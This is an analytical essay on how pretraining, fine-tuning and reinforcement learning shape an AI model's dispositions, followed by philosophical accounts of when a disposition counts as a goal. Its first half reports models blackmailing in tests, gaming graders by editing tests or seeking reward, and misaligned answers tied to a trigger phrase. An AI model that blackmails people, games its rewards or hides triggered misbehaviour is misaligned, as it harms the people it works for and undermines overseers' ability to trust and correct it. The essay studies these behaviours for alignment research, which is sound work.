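Training a model to write bad code can affect what it says about ruling the world. The usual explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Representing what kind of people writers are and what they want helps the model predict what they will write next. Before fine-tuning, it therefore probably has some representation of a careless programmer, a saboteur and a conscientious adviser.

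Fine-tuning on flawed code can then change what the model does about each type of flaw separately, or it can strengthen a general representation of someone who means harm. If 6,000 examples contain 100 equally common types of flaw, each type appears in only 60 examples, but all 6,000 strengthen the general representation. That representation also affects the model's answers on other subjects. Code for a security class involves no ill will, so it should not strengthen the same representation, and Betley and colleagues found that it did not.

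Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar view of blackmail. They concluded that it came mainly from a gap in Claude's earlier training, rather than from training that had accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. In a situation that this training did not cover, the model seems to have fallen back on the behavior that pretraining had taught it to predict from an AI in a dramatic story.

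In one test, Claude behaved worse when the researchers gave the assistant a different name, as if some of its good conduct were tied to the character called Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct in the tests, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. In another experiment, training on a large set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents persisted after reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

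Other researchers have found that what a model learns before fine-tuning affects how far the effects of fine-tuning spread. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned them identically. Models that had read about different values could end up with different values. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted the model's activity in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test questions, as we would expect if both shifts depended on something general.

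Reinforcement learning may change little of what a model has already learned. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the changes to a model's internal features were small, gradual and concentrated in features related to formatting. Directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the performance improvement from reinforcement learning. These results concern task performance and may not hold for a model's aims.

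The essay *How does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that heavy reinforcement learning does more than select among characters from pretraining. It can also make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read and less faithful to how the model reached its answer, which selecting a different human-like character would not explain. The more of this training a model has had, the less safely we can guess its aims from the characters in its pretraining text.

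Even if the explanation is right, strengthening a character does not necessarily create an aim. A model may have learned to talk like a saboteur without learning to keep looking for ways to do damage. But a good enough imitation of a saboteur would keep looking too, so tests that block some means of doing damage would give the same result for the imitation and a real saboteur.

### Which traits spread under varied training

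In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why traits such as a habit of editing tests or a tendency to work out what the grader rewards can become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward.

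Our own rough count shows why. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at tasks during training. Each environment has its own trick that earns reward, which the model initially uses in one attempt in 100. In one attempt in 10,000, whatever the environment, the model works out what the grader rewards and does that. The table shows how often training could reinforce each strategy before either became more common.

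| Strategy | One environment | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| The trick for a particular environment | 10,000 times | 10 times |
| Working out what the grader rewards | 100 times | 100 times |

With one environment, the trick gets 100 times as much reinforcement as reward-seeking. With 1,000 environments, each trick works in only one, so reward-seeking gets ten times as much reinforcement as any single trick. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments to have the same advantage. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a more careful mathematical model, found a similar trade-off. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it was at the start.

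The count assumes that reinforcing reward-seeking in one environment strengthens it in the others, the kind of spread the pretraining explanation describes. It also leaves out competition between strategies. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which an already common strategy gets more reinforcement and becomes even more common. A model that starts with a strong tendency to help the user may therefore never try reward-seeking often enough for it to catch up.

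Helping the user also works in many environments, so varied training should favour it too. It does better than reward-seeking only where the grader penalises cheating that the user wouldn't want, and it does worse where cheating is rewarded. Varied training can correct mistakes like the useless key-collecting in Keys and Chests and still favour reward-seeking if enough of its graders are easy to fool.

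Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several training set-ups. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 fits the prediction about variety, but Højmark and colleagues did not compare o3's training run with one on less varied tasks. A better test would be to train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of attempts, and then put each copy in an environment unlike any of them. If the prediction is right, the copies with more varied training should more often try to find out how the new grader works. The researchers could then hide the grading instructions but leave a record of past scores where the model could look, and see whether it finds and uses this new means to a high score.

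### Training that stays narrow

In Anthropic's experience, the effects of training don't always carry over to new contexts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In Kutasov's experiments, training on situations much like the blackmail test reduced misconduct in that test but did not improve the model's results in separate audits of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the training had solved the problem.

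Similarly, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, after safety training on ordinary conversations, their model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Bad behaviour can also be limited to certain prompts, as in a version of Betley and colleagues' model that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase.

These results are compatible with the pretraining explanation, because a model can represent the context it is in as well as a character. If every training example is a conversation, "behave well in conversations" fits the examples as well as "behave well" does, just as "collect keys" fitted the training mazes. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this when they added tool descriptions, which the model never needed, and more varied instructions to the safety training. The model's conduct as an agent then improved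 faster, though the users' requests were unchanged.

In the experiment with the 52 biases, the five withheld biases came from the same documents as the other 47 and concerned the same reward models, so they were fairly similar to what the researchers had reinforced. Researchers could withhold less similar outcomes, for example by reinforcing only biases about written answers and then testing biases about which files an agent opens or which supplier it buys from. If the model exploited biases about recipes but not about files, it would have learned something more general than 47 separate habits but less general than an aim to please reward models in every setting.

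## When a disposition counts as a goal

Suppose a language model has learned to please reward models in what it writes, but not when it opens files or buys paper. Two assessors could agree about all its test results and still disagree about whether pleasing reward models is one of its goals. Psychologists and philosophers use "goal" in several senses, some of which give opposite answers for the same agent.

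### Belief and desire

The psychologists' account of goal-directed action closely matches what philosophers call the standard story of action. *Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021) describes the standard story as the view that a bodily movement is an action if its causes are a desire for some state of the world and a belief that the movement will bring that state about. For example, Ana acts if her hand moves towards a cup because she wants to hold it and believes that reaching for it will let her do so.

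Ana's belief and desire might instead make her so nervous that her arm jerks and happens to land beside the cup. They would cause the movement, but it would not be an action. Dickinson's definition, which *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes, excludes such cases by requiring the two representations to interact in a way that "rationalizes" the action. For example, what a rat knows about the lever and how much it values pellets must together make pressing the lever sensible.

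Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine turned this into two testable criteria. Devaluation tests for desire, while contingency degradation, or swapping the supplies behind two hatches, tests for belief.

An animal can pass the test of sensitivity to an outcome's value but fail the test of sensitivity to what its action causes. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* reports an experiment in which researchers reactivated rats' memory of a trained action and gave some of them a drug that can disrupt such memories. The drugged rats still responded to a change in the value of the outcome, but seemed less sensitive to a change in what the action caused. They may no longer have been acting to get the outcome, because poking their noses into the place where food arrives also declines when the food loses value. Dickinson and Pérez word their belief criterion to exclude such cases.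 A rat meets both criteria if it has learned two actions that earn different foods and, when one food loses value, cuts back only on the action that earned it.

Liljeholm doubts that this amounts to a full theory of agency, because it combines what an action causes and how good the result is into a single value. Suppose one room has a lever that always gives food and another that always gives water, while in a second room each lever gives food or water at random. To someone equally hungry and thirsty, all four levers have the same value. But after a large meal, only the first room lets that person choose water. Liljeholm proposes measuring how much the levers differ in their chances of giving food or water, separately from their value. This measure is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the first room and 0 for the second. In the second room, an agent with a goal has no reason to act differently from an agent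 with a habit, so an assessor should avoid testing there.

### A history of the right kind

Butlin defines agency by how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system comes to trigger pecking because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets. Dretske holds that this is enough to make the pecking an action.

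But AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, meets the same conditions. Its internal pattern for pandas comes to trigger the label "panda" because the pattern correlates with pandas, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin attributes the difference to AlexNet's labels having no effect on which picture it receives next. He therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning it must favour outputs for what they make possible later. Reinforcement learning does this, even in simple versions that average the total reward following each action and never record which state came next.

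This has some surprising results:

- A policy whose weights are frozen after training is still an agent, because its outputs still come from that learning.
- A network that learned by imitation to copy the policy perfectly is not an agent.
- A program that plans using rules supplied by a programmer isn't one either, because it has learned nothing.
- A language model that has learned only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its predictions in training had no effect on the text it saw next.

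Reinforcement learning on whole answers presumably changes whether a language model's dispositions count as goals, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the whole answer.

The perfect copy is the hardest of these to accept. It would pass and fail the same tests as the original, so calling only one of them an agent cannot help predict what it will do. But the history does provide a standard of success. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, and on this account a trained system can likewise have a goal and fail to achieve it.

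Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding kind of agency. Systems that use a model of their environment to search forward can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The Q-learning rat can't do this, though it is still a minimal agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would exclude the rat altogether, because it requires an agent to be able to model what its actions would bring about.

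Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, also describes such a system as having preferences but no beliefs. It ranks the actions available in each situation without storing any model of how the world works. He argues from this that preferences could have evolved before beliefs, but warns that programmers often help these systems by giving them a tidy description of their surroundings. The Q-learning rat, however, ranks actions rather than outcomes. Its preference for the left lever isn't a preference for pellets, so it doesn't satisfy the desire criterion.

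### Planning without a separate model

The Sokoban-playing network described earlier is harder to classify. It learned by reinforcement, so it is a minimal agent whether or not it plans. But it has no component we could label as its model of the game, because the weights that encode how boxes move are part of the same network that chooses its moves.

A separate model shouldn't be necessary if acting for a reason only requires that a prediction of an action's effects helps determine the choice. The network seems to meet this requirement. Its connections encode how a push moves a box, it uses them to extend routes, and researchers changed what it did by editing a route. It also extends routes backwards from the targets, so "forward search" describes only part of the process. But people also act for a reason when they work backwards from a flight's departure time to decide when to leave home.

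The networks that played the two-step task probably don't qualify as having a goal. If they had memorised which button to press for each belief about which room was good, they chose without predicting where a button led.

Storing the model in the weights probably makes it harder to correct. Suppose each push now moves a box two squares. A program with a separate model could change that one fact and make a new plan. The Sokoban network would probably need retraining, although researchers could check this by letting it watch a few of the new pushes before its first puzzle. If it still planned for one-square pushes, it could act for reasons on any new board but couldn't combine its goal with new facts about how boxes move.

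### Desire as what drives learning

According to the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. An outcome that could never drive learning would therefore not be desired for its own sake, however often the organism brought it about.

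Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains that a desire is a lasting way in which the reward system is organised. It can exist while no learning is happening, just as a bulb can be wired to a switch that nobody has pressed. An outcome that has never been rewarding can therefore be desired, provided that it would drive learning if it occurred.

The theory deals well with Radioman, a philosophers' example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If desires were just dispositions to act, he would want radios to be on, which seems wrong. Schroeder and his co-author Nomy Arpaly can say that he has no such desire because a playing radio doesn't act as a reward for him.

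The theory also allows things that cannot move or feel to have desires. Tan argues in *Can machines have desires?* that this makes desires in machines seem much less strange. But it is unclear what would count as the reward system of a trained network. If the training program is part of the agent, the agent desires whatever the reward function rewards, even if its policy has learned to pursue something else. If it isn't, the policy may have no reward system and therefore no desires. In either case, the policy could not have acquired a desire for something the reward function leaves out.

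The Radioman example doesn't settle whether an agent can pursue an unrewarded outcome. It is convincing partly because all he does is turn on radios. If he also bought batteries, repaired broken radios and asked neighbours to turn theirs on, most people would say he wanted radios to be on, whatever his reward system was doing.

Pober raises a different objection, using the example of Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and is disgusted by the idea, but tries them to be polite and loves them. The original theory implies that she had desired them, or something that tastes like them, all along. Pober thinks it more natural to say that she acquired the desire at dinner. He therefore identifies desires with what the reward system expects to be rewarding. Only an expectation can explain why someone sets out to get a thing, since the reward itself comes afterward.

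Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected this idea in 2014 because desires, unlike predictions, can't be true or false. Pober answers that they are mistaken about what desires must be like. The disagreement matters for trained agents because a cached value is an expectation of reward that also determines what the agent does. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, a cached value is more like a belief about the future than a desire.

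### Desire as what predicts behaviour

According to Daniel Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system whose behaviour we can predict by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires, is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". This test doesn't depend on how the system was trained or how it works internally. *Intentional Systems* (1971) adds that a thing is such a system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

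Dennett's view is more demanding when conditions vary, although it sounds as though it would let almost anything have goals. "It wants the object" and "it always goes right" predict the same walk across a room until someone moves the object. The view therefore gives an assessor a reason to test a system under new conditions, because a description tested under only one set of conditions hasn't had much chance to fail.

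### Three cases

The table shows how the four accounts apply to a rat short of sodium that approaches a lever associated with salt, an agent that collects useless keys, and a language model whose stated preference is to save pandas over jellyfish but whose writing is no better when it is meant to save pandas.

| What makes something a goal | Salt, for the rat | Useless keys, for the agent | Saving pandas, for the model |
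|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and desire control the action | Desire yes, belief not shown | Not shown | Not in its writing |
| Training selected actions for it | Probably not | No, the keys are a failed means | No |
| It would drive reward-based learning | Yes | No | Probably not |
| It gives the best prediction | In part | In part | Only for what it chooses |

The rat met the desire criterion when its need for sodium changed what it approached. But approaching the lever had never produced salt, so the behaviour doesn't show that the rat had a belief about what its action would cause. The rapid change also suggests that the rat was responding to a signal, since *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* confirms that actions learned for an outcome usually require incentive learning before a change in need affects them.

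Butlin leaves applying his account to animals for later work, but the account would probably lead to the same answer, because nothing the rats did during training had affected when the salt came. On Schroeder's theory, the rat desires salt because tasting it would now be rewarding. Pober's version has the same implication if the rat's excitement at the lever means that it already expected a reward. The two versions lead to different answers for the thirsty rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty. Like Marge, these rats apparently didn't expect the drink to be rewarding, although it would have been. They also didn't favour the action that had earned it, which supports Pober's view that expectations are what move an animal to act.

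If we treat the rat as wanting salt, we can correctly predict which lever it will go to and how much salt water it will drink that night. We would not predict that it will chew a lever that does nothing, unless we also assume that it mistakenly thinks chewing helps.

The two accounts disagree most about the key-collecting agent. Training strengthened key-collecting because keys led to chests, so on Butlin's account, collecting a useless key is a failed attempt at the goal the agent has had all along. Someone using Dennett's approach might say the agent is succeeding at a different goal, having keys. Butlin's description fits the designer's complaint that the agent does its job badly, while the other fits the safety researcher's worry that it is competently pursuing a different goal.

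The agent spent some episodes chasing pictures of keys, which counts against saying that its goal is to have keys. On Schroeder's theory, a key can affect learning by signalling that a chest is coming, but this makes it a cue for a reward, not a reward itself. Pober notes that such cues can come to be desired for their own sake, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

The language model ranks outcomes consistently, but the ranking does not affect its work. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate parts of the question of whether such a model has beliefs and desires, and this model seems to have the representations without the dispositions. On Butlin's account, this result is unsurprising, since training presumably rewarded the model for writing well and never for saving pandas.

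One could still argue that the model has a strong desire that is poorly connected to its efforts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a very sleepy parent may be less inclined to help a child without caring about the child any less. But we can tell that the parent cares from what they do when awake. For the model, we would need a situation in which its preference changes what it does, perhaps the order for office paper suggested earlier.

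### The form and content of a goal

Some disagreements about goals come from confusing how an agent represents a goal (its form) with what the goal is (its content). Abel and Ho compare this distinction to the one between a sentence's grammar and its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form is a set of rewards and the content is how those rewards rank policies. Eating out less and cooking at home more are similar in content, but the second is easier to plan for because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

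Suppose a chest is worth 1 to an agent. Picking up a key is worth 0.5, but the agent loses 0.5 when it uses the key or finishes the game still holding it. If it collects three keys and opens two chests, its total is

2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2

which is what it would get if only chests counted. The keys always cancel out, so the two sets of rewards rank every policy in the same order. Researchers who found that a key had a positive value inside this agent might conclude that it pursued keys as an end, but keys would make no difference to which policy it preferred.

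If the agent never lost the 0.5, the content would change, and the agent would gain by collecting useless keys. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who is rewarded for beating yesterday's time. Unless slowing down carries a matching penalty, the runner's best strategy is to repeatedly slow down and then improve.

There are also goals that simple rewards cannot express. Suppose an agent passes two junctions, and its only goal is to turn the same way at both. Suppose also that each reward can depend only on the current junction and turn. For left–left to beat left–right, left must earn more than right at the second junction. But for right–right to beat right–left, right must earn more than left there, so no rewards can satisfy both conditions. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that this kind of limitation is general. An assessor who looks for an agent's goal by searching for a simple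 reward function that fits its behaviour could therefore miss a coherent goal.

Content alone doesn't settle whether an agent has a goal in the psychologists' sense, since the program with cached values and the planner ranked the two levers identically until the pellets lost their value. Abel and Ho also distinguish goals from desires, which may have no effect on behaviour. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, likewise thinks many philosophers confuse goals with desires that involve feeling. In Abel and Ho's terms, the model's preference for pandas looks more like a desire than a goal.

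### What the word adds

Calling a disposition a goal helps us predict what an agent will do in situations we haven't listed, and nobody has a complete list. Suppose ten levers give ten different foods, and an experimenter can spoil any combination of them. A complete list would need an entry for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If we instead say that the agent presses levers to get unspoiled food, we need to know only which lever gives which food and which foods are spoiled. If the experimenter replaces one lever with a chain, and the agent has seen what the chain does, we can also predict that the agent will pull it for unspoiled food, although the list has no entry for chains.

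Dennett makes a similar point in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. A Martian who predicts human affairs by tracking physical events has to follow every turn those events take. A human who knows what people want can predict the result without tracking the events, because the same result comes about despite many physical variations. The human's successful prediction would seem miraculous to the Martian.

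The sceptic could rightly add "does whatever it thinks will get it food" to the list of dispositions, but this is very nearly the definition of desire that many philosophers already accept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, to desire something is to be disposed to take "whatever actions" one believes are likely to bring it about. A sceptic who adds this disposition to the list has therefore accepted the claim and is objecting only to the word.

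The word "whatever" matters in that definition. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and becomes so nervous that they serve that way. The player does what they believe will cause a fault, but doesn't want to fault, and wouldn't step over the line to cause one if the serve went well. A language model that reads about chocolate in recipes and then adds chocolate could be in a similar position, so it helps to block the usual means and see whether the model finds another.

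Repeating such a test with different means would guard against a lucky guess and show which situations the description covers. If a model finds new ways to write text that reward models rate highly, but passes up a purchase that it correctly predicts they would rate just as highly, we can say that it aims for high ratings when it writes, but we don't yet have grounds to predict how it will spend a company's money.
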